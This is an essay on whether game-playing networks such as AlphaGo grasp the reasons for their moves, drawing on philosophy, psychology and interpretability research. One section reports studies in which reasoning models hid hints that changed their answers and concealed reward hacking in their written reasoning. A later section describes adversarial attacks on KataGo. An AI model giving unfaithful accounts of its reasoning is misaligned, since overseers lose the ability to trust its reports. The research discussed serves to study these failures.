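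AlphaGo might lack knowledge of a fact. Stanley and Williamson don't think that doing something is enough for knowing how to do it. Their example is Hannah, who digests food but doesn't know how to digest food. They would presumably treat the ribosome the same way. AlphaGo is a harder case because its search estimates that one move is better than another, the estimate is usually right and comes from a reliable process, and the program acts on it. Whether AlphaGo thereby knows that the move is better depends on whether it has beliefs at all, which is a dispute about minds in general rather than about skill.

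Neither side requires someone who knows what to do to be able to say why. Ryle thought that experts in a discipline often can't tell us what they know and can only show it. In a later article, *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson insist that we can also act automatically on knowledge of facts. A baseball outfielder knows when to raise his mitt even though he raises it without deliberating. Tanney adds that everyday speech hardly distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge. She takes "my puppy knows how to sit on command" and "my puppy knows that he should sit" to be two ways of saying the same thing. If Carroll was speaking in this everyday way, "it knows what to do" meant little more than that AlphaGo reliably finds good moves.

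### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of knowledge *tacit*. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he analysed riding a bicycle. When the bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider turns the handlebars to that side, and the resulting curve brings it upright. For a given tilt, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

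Cyclists don't seem to need to know the rule, even tacitly. The formula describes what successful steering has in common, and a rider could satisfy it by responding to the feeling of falling, without anything in her that corresponds to the square of the speed. Ryle had already dismissed as a "shuffle" the similar claim that skilful chess players "implicitly" accept maxims they have never formulated, and his objection seems to hold for cyclists. Similarly, a Go teacher may find a principle that fits thousands of AlphaGo's moves, but we would have to examine the network itself to find out whether its weights contain that principle.

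Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge involves a special kind of attention. Someone hammering in a nail attends to the nail, and is aware of the handle against her palm only as part of attending to the nail. Nothing in AlphaGo obviously corresponds to this. If we call its knowledge tacit, we keep one feature of Polanyi's idea, the inability to put the knowledge into words, and leave out most of the rest.

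### Habit and skill

Ryle did not count every reliable performance as intelligent. He contrasted drill, which produces blind habits, with training, which produces skills. Drill can teach a circus seal complicated tricks. A recruit who learns to read maps acquires a skill, because he learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them, and so becomes "a judge of his own performance".

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, apply this contrast to computer programs. They think a chess program with hand-written rules has its ability the way a glass has its fragility, as a fixed result of how it is built. It will not adapt even if the same strategy beats it repeatedly. A reinforcement-learning system has to acquire its ability by acting and getting feedback, which makes it more like an animal that practises. Among the abilities of such systems, they liken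 pole balancing to a habit and playing Go to a skill. They add that, unlike a human skill, a trained network's ability doesn't get rusty and can be copied whole to another machine in a single step.

Copying AlphaGo causes a problem for Kasirzadeh and McGeer's classification. A copy has never practised anything, yet it plays exactly as well as the original, so a history of practice can't be what makes its play skilful. AlphaGo also didn't learn during its match with Lee Sedol, because DeepMind had stopped training the networks beforehand. For Ryle, a skilled agent is still learning while she performs. By that standard, AlphaGo's networks during the match were closer to the hand-written chess program than Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest.

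The search partly makes up for this, since it can abandon a move that looked good at first. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that in the game AlphaGo lost, the program made its mistake on move 79 but only realised this around move 87. By "realised" he meant that its estimated chance of winning fell. So AlphaGo can detect that a game has gone wrong, but it can't work out which habit of judgment caused the mistake and play the next game differently, as Lee could.

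Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that habit and skill differ mainly in degree, but Bäckström and Gustafsson, in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, read Ryle as treating them as two distinct categories. On their reading, no habit becomes a skill just by becoming more varied, so the huge variety of positions AlphaGo can handle doesn't settle whether it has skill or only habit. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether any system like AlphaGo understands why one strategy works better than another or only adjusts to the rewards it receives.

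### Three conditions that look alike

When something does the right thing and can't say why, it may be for any of three reasons:

- **Nothing in it represents the reason.** No state of the system stands for the consideration that makes the behaviour a good one.
- **It represents the reason but can't report it.** Some state stands for the consideration and affects what the system does, but that state doesn't inform whatever produces its explanations.
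- **It has no language.** This leaves open whether it represents the reason.

Cases of severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, show that we can infer little from a lack of language alone. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men who could no longer reliably use a sentence's grammar to work out who had done what to whom. The men could still do calculations with brackets and subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. They kept much of their ability to follow the rules of a calculation after losing the means to explain it.

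Even if the gazelle had language, it probably couldn't explain why it leaps. It might tell us that it had seen a wild dog and felt like leaping. It must represent the dog in some way, and roughly how near the dog is, since it adjusts its behaviour to both. But there is no evidence that it represents the fact that a demanding leap shows how fit it is.

AlphaGo has no language either, but a programmer could easily make it state some of its reasons. A few lines of code could turn the numbers in the search tree into "I estimate a 65% chance of winning with this move and 55% with that one". The sentence would be true, but neither it nor the search tree would show what makes the first move better. To explain that, we would need to know what the networks represent and have a way to translate it into words.

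| | What it probably represents | What may be missing | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | the predator and how close it is | what the leap signals, and why the signal works | none |
| AlphaGo | that one move has a better estimate than another | what makes the estimate better, at least in terms that people use | none |
| Human expert | many of the considerations for and against an action | how the right action came to mind, and some of the cues | yes |

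### What experts can tell us

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different levels to think aloud while they chose a move. He published the results in 1946, and an English translation, *Thought and Choice in Chess*, followed in 1965. The grandmasters chose better moves than the strong amateurs, but they didn't consider many more moves or look much further ahead. They often turned to the important features of a position almost at once. Later studies found that stronger players do search somewhat deeper, so judging a position well at first sight is only part of their advantage.

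William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) studied what such players see at a glance. A master, a good club player and a beginner looked for five seconds at positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild each one from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. Three players is a very small sample, but later research confirmed the large difference for real positions and found a small advantage for masters on random ones too.

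Chase and Simon inferred that chess masters have learned to recognise a great many patterns, and that a familiar pattern can bring a suitable move to mind. AlphaGo's policy network does something similar. Many masters write books explaining their moves, and the explanations help other people to play better, but masters can't observe how a move occurred to them. In Dennett's terms, they are good at explaining what a move is for ("what for?") but poor at explaining the process that produced it ("how come?"). The reverse is true of AlphaGo's engineers.

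Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as early as possible. Professional chick sexers do this on the first day by looking at a tiny structure inside the chick's vent. They handle about a thousand chicks an hour and make very few mistakes. They have a reputation for being unable to explain their skill, and philosophers sometimes say that sexers have no idea how they do it.

Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how much of the skill people could put into words. In their 1987 study, people with no experience judged the sex of day-old chicks from 18 photographs of their vents. They got 60.5% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Biederman and Shiffrar then gave them a short instruction that told them where to look and that the structure bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. On the same pictures in a new order, the novices got 84% right, about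 as good as a group of professional sexers.

The reputation is largely undeserved, at least for the rule that matters most. The Japanese researchers who developed the method had also described the structure in print decades earlier. However, a novice who has read the instruction can't sort a thousand live chicks in an hour. She still has to learn to hold the chick, expose the structure and recognise unusual shapes at a glance, and no one has found an instruction that replaces practice for these skills.

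### Wrong explanations of one's own choices

An expert who says "I don't know how I do it" may be right. Confident explanations that are false are more troubling. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of these in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The share who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers mentioned qualities of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of them denied it.

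Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually answer such questions by asking themselves what a plausible cause would be, as they would with a stranger's behaviour. This often gives the right answer, because a plausible cause is often the real one. The shoppers were wrong about what caused their preference. But being on the right is no reason to think that a stocking is better made, and there may have been no other reason, available to them or not, that they failed to report.

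Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% if we include those who later said they had suspected something.

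Most of the others explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so those details can't have been why they chose the other one. These explanations were about as confident and specific as those for real choices. The participants had only a few seconds with faces of strangers, and nothing depended on the decision, so we shouldn't conclude that people are usually this wrong about why they married or changed jobs. But the experiment shows that a fluent and sincere explanation can come from a process that had nothing to do with the choice.

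### Machines that explain themselves

AlphaGo can't make mistakes of this kind because it offers no explanations, but a large language model can. It is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to answer questions, including questions about how it reached an answer. Researchers can therefore compare the reason it states with what happened inside the network.

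*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, makes such a comparison. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model out of parts that are easier to interpret, traced which parts influenced the answer, and checked some of the results by intervening in the original model. They found two parallel processes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together these give 95.

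When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. The model probably learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right. Ryle similarly remarked that giving good advice about how to behave takes abilities that behaving well does not, and that a person may have either without the other.

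The question came after the sum, too late for the explanation to influence the answer. Many newer models instead write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make it more accurate. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint made a model change its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

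In the other cases, some of the reasoning steps may have helped to produce the answer, but the reasoning left out a consideration that changed the model's answer. In a second experiment, the team trained models in settings where they could earn reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2%.

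Models are sometimes right about themselves, though. Later in 2025, Lindsey tested whether a model could report a state he had put there. He recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while the model was doing something else. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have guessed it from the text, and some of its reports therefore do depend on its internal states.

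Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as if the model had given that answer, and asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said that it was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its activity from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for choosing it. Apparently it had checked something about its earlier state and then made up the reason. All these results concern models from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may well be different for newer models.

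### What a stated reason is evidence of

The cases so far suggest that we can better test whether a consideration influenced a system by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes than by asking the system. The hints passed this test even when the models didn't mention them. The school method of carrying the 1 failed, although the model did mention it. AlphaGo's search results also pass, because AlphaGo would have played something other than move 37 if the search had found a refutation.

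So a system can respond to a consideration without being able to state it. This shows that a being can be moved by a reason it can't put into words, unless only beings with language can have reasons. Someone might want to add that condition. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, connected acting intentionally with a certain kind of "Why?" question. But the men with aphasia make it hard to require that the agent can answer the question at the time. Responding to a consideration may also not be enough for being moved by a reason, since a thermostat responds to the temperature. The real disagreement is about what else is required, and a lack of speech doesn't settle that.

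Being able to state a reason isn't enough either. Ryle confessed that, while filling and lighting his pipe, he often persuaded himself to smoke less. He had a good reason, could state it and sincerely agreed with it, but he didn't act on it.

A stated reason does show that the speaker has the concepts the explanation uses and knows what would count as a good reason for the action. In people it often shows more, because a person who gives a reason usually lets others hold her to it. Dennett told Carroll that human minds differ from all others because people are obliged to articulate reasons, and that we learn to do so imperfectly. Someone who has told her colleagues that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire another with even less, so her explanation may affect what she does next even if it was false when she gave it.

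A reason that has been put into words can also be passed on. The novices who looked at photographs of chicks improved from 60.5% to 84% because someone had found the right sentence and they could act on it. AlphaGo could not have improved by being given a sentence and would have needed more games.

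## What tests show about how much game-playing networks grasp

AlphaGo can't tell anyone what it represents, so researchers have to find out by other means. They can look inside a network for concepts and plans, or search for positions in which its skill breaks down. DeepMind never released AlphaGo's networks, so nearly all the evidence comes from other programs:

| Program | Game | Relation to AlphaGo | What researchers tested |
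|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | chess | DeepMind's own successor | mainly the network, partly with its search |
| Leela Chess Zero | chess | a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's design | mainly the network, without search |
| KataGo | Go | independent, but built on similar principles | the whole program, with search |
| DRC | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | a different design with no tree search | the network, which is the whole program |

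### Reading a network's activity

When a network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called its activity. *Probing* means training a simple classifier to predict some fact about the position from these numbers. If the classifier does well on positions it was not trained on, the activity contains that information in a form that is easy to extract. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the fact itself.

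McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find out when and where human chess concepts appear in the network. One of the team was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts for each one. Some were as simple as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as the safety of the king, came from the hand-written rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For concepts with a numerical value, the probe's prediction was

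w · z + b

where z is the list of 16,384 numbers from one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The team's method pushed most of the weights to zero, so each probe could use only a small part of the activity. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from the network. After 64,000 of the million training steps, their score was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. AlphaZero's training included no human games, so it can't have learned any of this by imitating people.

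McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately. AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account already.

A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses a concept, or even has it. Suppose a network only counts the pieces on the board. A probe could use that count to tell whether the game has reached the endgame, since few pieces are left by then, although nothing in the network represents "endgame". McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and can't rule out such cases. Some concepts, including several to do with pawns, also remained hard to read throughout. This might be a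 fault of the probes or a real difference between AlphaZero's chess and ours.

### Changing the activity

*Intervention* means altering a network's activity and watching whether its move changes. It gives stronger evidence than probing, because altering information that the network carries but never uses should have no effect. But an artificial change may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and then we may learn little from its behaviour about how it normally works.

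Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reduced this risk by copying activity from one real run of the network into another. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its search, so any looking ahead would have to happen inside the network. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn must capture it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network might choose the knight move because such sacrifices often work in similar positions, or because of the rook move that follows.

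To find out, the team made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly changed what Leela would play. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the activity for a single square into the run on the original position. They could do this because Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. If the activity on h4 carries information about the coming checkmate, replacing it should make the network less likely to play the knight to g6.

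It did, and the same thing happened across some 22,500 puzzles. Replacing the activity on the square of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer. A reduction of that size lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%. The team also replaced the activity on each of the other squares, except the square they had changed and the one the first move goes to. The largest of these effects averaged only 0.55.

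Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 lowers a 50% probability to 18%). The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe could predict the player's next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

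The team chose puzzles that a weaker version of Leela got wrong and the full network got right, since those were the most likely to require looking ahead. Because these weren't typical positions, the results show that the network sometimes looks ahead, not that it always does. They also concern one line of play at a time, whereas a human player compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this last point using 609 puzzles that offered two roughly equally good lines. Interfering with the later move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz also found traces of the player's third move in the sequence and faint traces of the fourth. The component that Jenner and colleagues found seemed to do the same job for later moves as for earlier ones, which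 suggests a fairly general method.

Cruz says the evidence can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. But it does rule out one kind of pattern matching, in which the network reacts to the shape of the current position and the coming checkmate has no influence. It remains unclear how general the method is, for instance whether it would still work if the rules of chess were slightly different.

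### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A network can also represent a good reason for a move and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would make if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move and the final layer replaced it with a worse one. In 87% of them, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

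The network was looking ahead even on the puzzles it failed. When the team repeated the earlier interventions on these puzzles, they found that the network still represented the future moves and that these still affected the probability of the right move. Leela's estimate of who would win also favoured the position after the right move in 97% of cases. The team suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To test this, they altered the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

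The preference for caution is often useful, because in most real games it is sensible not to sacrifice the queen. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had been getting right. With enough time, Leela's tree search also finds the moves that the network discards. But the network on its own is a little like Ryle, whose good reasons for smoking his pipe less did not make him smoke less. So an intervention can show that a consideration has an effect inside a network without showing that it decides what the network does.

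### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

No one can yet follow Leela's look-ahead step by step. Researchers have come closer with DRC, a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle impossible. DRC learned the game by reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaGo, it has no tree search, and its designers gave it no model of what happens when it moves.

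Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, they trained a probe to predict whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes were given only the network's activity for that square, and they did far better than probes given the board itself.

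The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these paths develop before the network moved. In one example, a short route to a target appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. The team then found that they could steer the network's behavior by altering the activity that represented the plans.

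Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its activity is organised in 96 channels, each a map of the board. Many channels stand for a direction, so a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets, and extends both until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

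The team tested this account by deleting what particular channels had stored from earlier moments. Deleting it from the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When the team matched that number by choosing 37 path channels at random, the drop was still 41.3%. Changing the numbers in the movement channels made the player take a different action in 88% of cases. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

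Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and they found no clear meaning for 21 of the channels. The comparison with the gazelle depends on a blocked corridor changing the plan, and the plan changing the move, before the player gets near the corridor. A sceptic might say that this is just numbers spreading along a grid, which only looks like planning when we draw arrows, but any account of how a brain plans will also end in steps that are not themselves planning.

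### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that the researcher already has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players might not have. They used its search to find a continuation that it preferred and several that it rejected. Then they looked for a list of weights, v, such that

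v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the continuations, where z is the network's activity. They preferred lists in which most of the weights were zero. Such a list picks out something that is more present when AlphaZero's plan goes well, and the team treated it as a candidate concept.

The team kept only the candidates whose example positions helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions of the same type, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't express them any better than human games did. To check that such lists of weights can affect play, they strengthened the ones for known human themes, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes.

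In the last stage, four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the new concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a second set based on the same concepts. In each test, a player had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages look more impressive than the raw scores because each player solved few puzzles. Grandmaster 1 went from no correct answers to five out of 12, and grandmaster 4 from six to seven out of 16. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Nobody took the second test without first studying the solutions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from easier puzzles. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

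In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a square that AlphaZero reached in two moves. AlphaZero first moved the bishop forward so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's new position weakens the shelter of Black's king, and in one line White can later exploit this by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what was good about it, having learned this from sequences of moves without any verbal explanation from AlphaZero.

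### What we know about Go networks

Fewer people have looked inside networks that play Go. Nicholas Tomlin and colleagues (2022) collected 10,000 games with comments by human players and trained probes to predict from a network's activity which Go terms a comment would contain. The probes worked to some extent on two policy networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's search also relied on a policy network trained by imitation.

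Haoxing Du and colleagues (2023) studied Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. They concentrated on ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Whether the chase succeeds may depend on a single stone on the far side. They found that the network's judgment of ladders depended on a small set of its components.

### How to beat a superhuman program

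Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games with KataGo searching deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. Although an amateur could beat the program, it had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

In Go, a group of stones is normally permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The attacking program let KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a large number of stones.

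More search did not remove this weakness. A later attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search made ten million visits per move. This is probably because the search relies on the network's estimates. If those estimates are wrong for every position in which the ring is in danger, looking further ahead mostly produces more wrong estimates until the search reaches the capture itself. It is less clear why the network misjudges rings. One idea is that it passes information from stone to stone along a group and counts the same information again when it comes back around the ring.

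The weakness is also easy to understand once pointed out. A member of Wang's team, a strong Go player, learned to set the trap without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs, so the problem was probably not a quirk of KataGo.

KataGo's developer began to include positions of this kind in its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested whether that was enough. An earlier attacker, which they adapted to a December 2023 version of KataGo, won 65% of its games. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo using 65,536 visits per move. The old attack had succeeded more often against the undefended program, so the training had helped but had not removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also trained a transformer, a different type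 of network, and a new attacker beat that too.

Nobody outside DeepMind could run these tests on AlphaGo. Its best-known failure came in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, but one game is not enough to show what kind of position it misjudged.

### Wasps, gulls and chess masters

Philosophers have long drawn conclusions from animals whose clever behaviour suddenly looks stupid. Their favourite example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket as food for its young. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the story, the wasp will repeat this however many times the experimenter moves the cricket, which shows that it is a mere automaton.

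The evidence for the story is weaker than its fame suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre in 1879, and its spread among cognitive scientists to Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter. The later experiments, the last of which Keijzer found in a 1985 study, don't support the story's clear message. Fabre himself described wasps from another colony that gave up after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that some wasps sometimes repeat themselves many times.

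Better evidence of rigid behaviour comes from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head. Pecking benefits the chick because it gets a parent to feed it, but the trigger is something like "long, thin, red and moving". In a gull's nest, an object that fits that description is nearly always the bill of a parent with food.

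KataGo's mistake with rings resembles the chick's mistake with the rod. KataGo's play normally fits the rule that a group is safe if the opponent can't capture it, but the rings show that the network's estimate tracks something slightly different, which agrees with safety in almost every position in ordinary games. This is evidence against the view that KataGo has exactly the concept of safety that Go players have, but it doesn't show that the network has nothing like it. Finding out how to fool KataGo took a great deal of computing, whereas the rod fools a chick without any special preparation.

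People have blind spots in their own areas of expertise too. Merim Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave strong chess players a position that could be won with a well-known five-move pattern or a less familiar three-move one. The players found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Strong players did find the shorter solution in a similar position where the familiar pattern didn't work. We still credit chess experts with a grasp of checkmate despite this blind spot.

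A breakdown shows where a skill ends, and often what the system was responding to, but it can't show on its own that the system grasped nothing within those limits. The difference in how KataGo and human players correct their mistakes does seem important. A chess player who is shown the shorter solution once, or a Go player who hears the trap explained in a few sentences, can use the advice in the next game. KataGo needed new training on many examples, and it still lost to variations of the same idea. This is stronger evidence against the generality of what it has learned than the original defeat was.

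### How much of the reason is in the network

These results make "it has no idea why" partly testable. The knight move to g6 is good because the rook can then give checkmate on h4. In puzzles like this one, Leela's network represents the later move, and its choice of the first depends on that representation. So part of the move's rationale is inside the network and affects what it chooses. No one has comparable evidence about the gazelle's leap. Whether having part of a rationale in this way amounts to understanding depends on what we mean by understanding.

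How much a network grasps can also differ from one move to the next. The same network may represent the checkmate in one puzzle, discard it in another, and play a third position from learned patterns alone. A general verdict on whether the program knows why it moves as it does would hide these differences.

AlphaGo's networks probably contained some of the concepts that Go players use, since probes have found traces of those concepts in other Go networks, including one trained by imitation. But nobody has published a test of what AlphaGo's networks represented at move 37. To find out whether anything in them corresponded to the idea that the move made all the stones work together, someone would have to run the networks on that position, alter their activity, and see whether they still chose the move.

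## Purpose as a pattern in behaviour

On one family of views, having a goal is just a matter of behaving in a certain way. A torpedo, a gazelle and a Go program could then all have goals in the same sense as a person, even if they work very differently inside. Researchers look inside a network to learn what it represents, but if these views are right, perhaps they don't need to do so to learn whether it has a goal.

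### Steering by error

The modern version of this idea came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was unsuccessful but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

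Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They don't think every machine has purposes in this sense. A clock is useful, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because reaching the ship is part of how it works.

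Such a torpedo relies on *negative feedback*: its remaining error controls what it does next. Suppose it points 16 degrees to the left of a stationary ship. If it corrects half of its error at each step, the error shrinks to 8 degrees, then 4, then 2. If it corrects two and a half times the error, it swings to 24 degrees on the right, then 36 on the left, then 54 on the right, and it misses, even though it was steering by the ship the whole time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with damage to a part of the brain called the cerebellum when they tried to bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

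Some purposeful systems also predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. AlphaGo would rank very high by number of predictions, since its search follows lines of play for dozens of moves. It also responds to feedback, because it searches again after each of its opponent's replies. Its estimated chance of winning serves roughly the same function as the torpedo's error.

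The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every step of the essay's argument. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that on the essay's definition of behaviour, even a motionless object behaves if other things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, where they described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was driven by a human being or by sensors and mechanical controls.

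For Taylor, the difference was that the driver wants to hit the man and believes that this is how to do it. But he used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor would say the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If belief requires so little, it is harder to explain why the guided car can't have beliefs.

### Many starts, many routes, one end

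Philosophers after 1943 tried to describe goal-directed behaviour more exactly. Ernest Nagel, building on work by Gerd Sommerhoff, named two marks of it. *Plasticity* means the system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. *Persistence* means that when something pushes the system off course, it adjusts to return. Nagel's example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90% whether we drink too much or sweat too much.

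But a marble in a bowl also has both marks. It reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, and it still gets there if we nudge it on the way down. Nagel therefore added a third condition, that the parts that together produce the result must be able to vary independently. The amount of water a person drinks and the amount her kidneys remove could in principle occur in any combination, so matching them takes a special organisation. The marble needs no such organisation, because the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity determine the force on it at each position.

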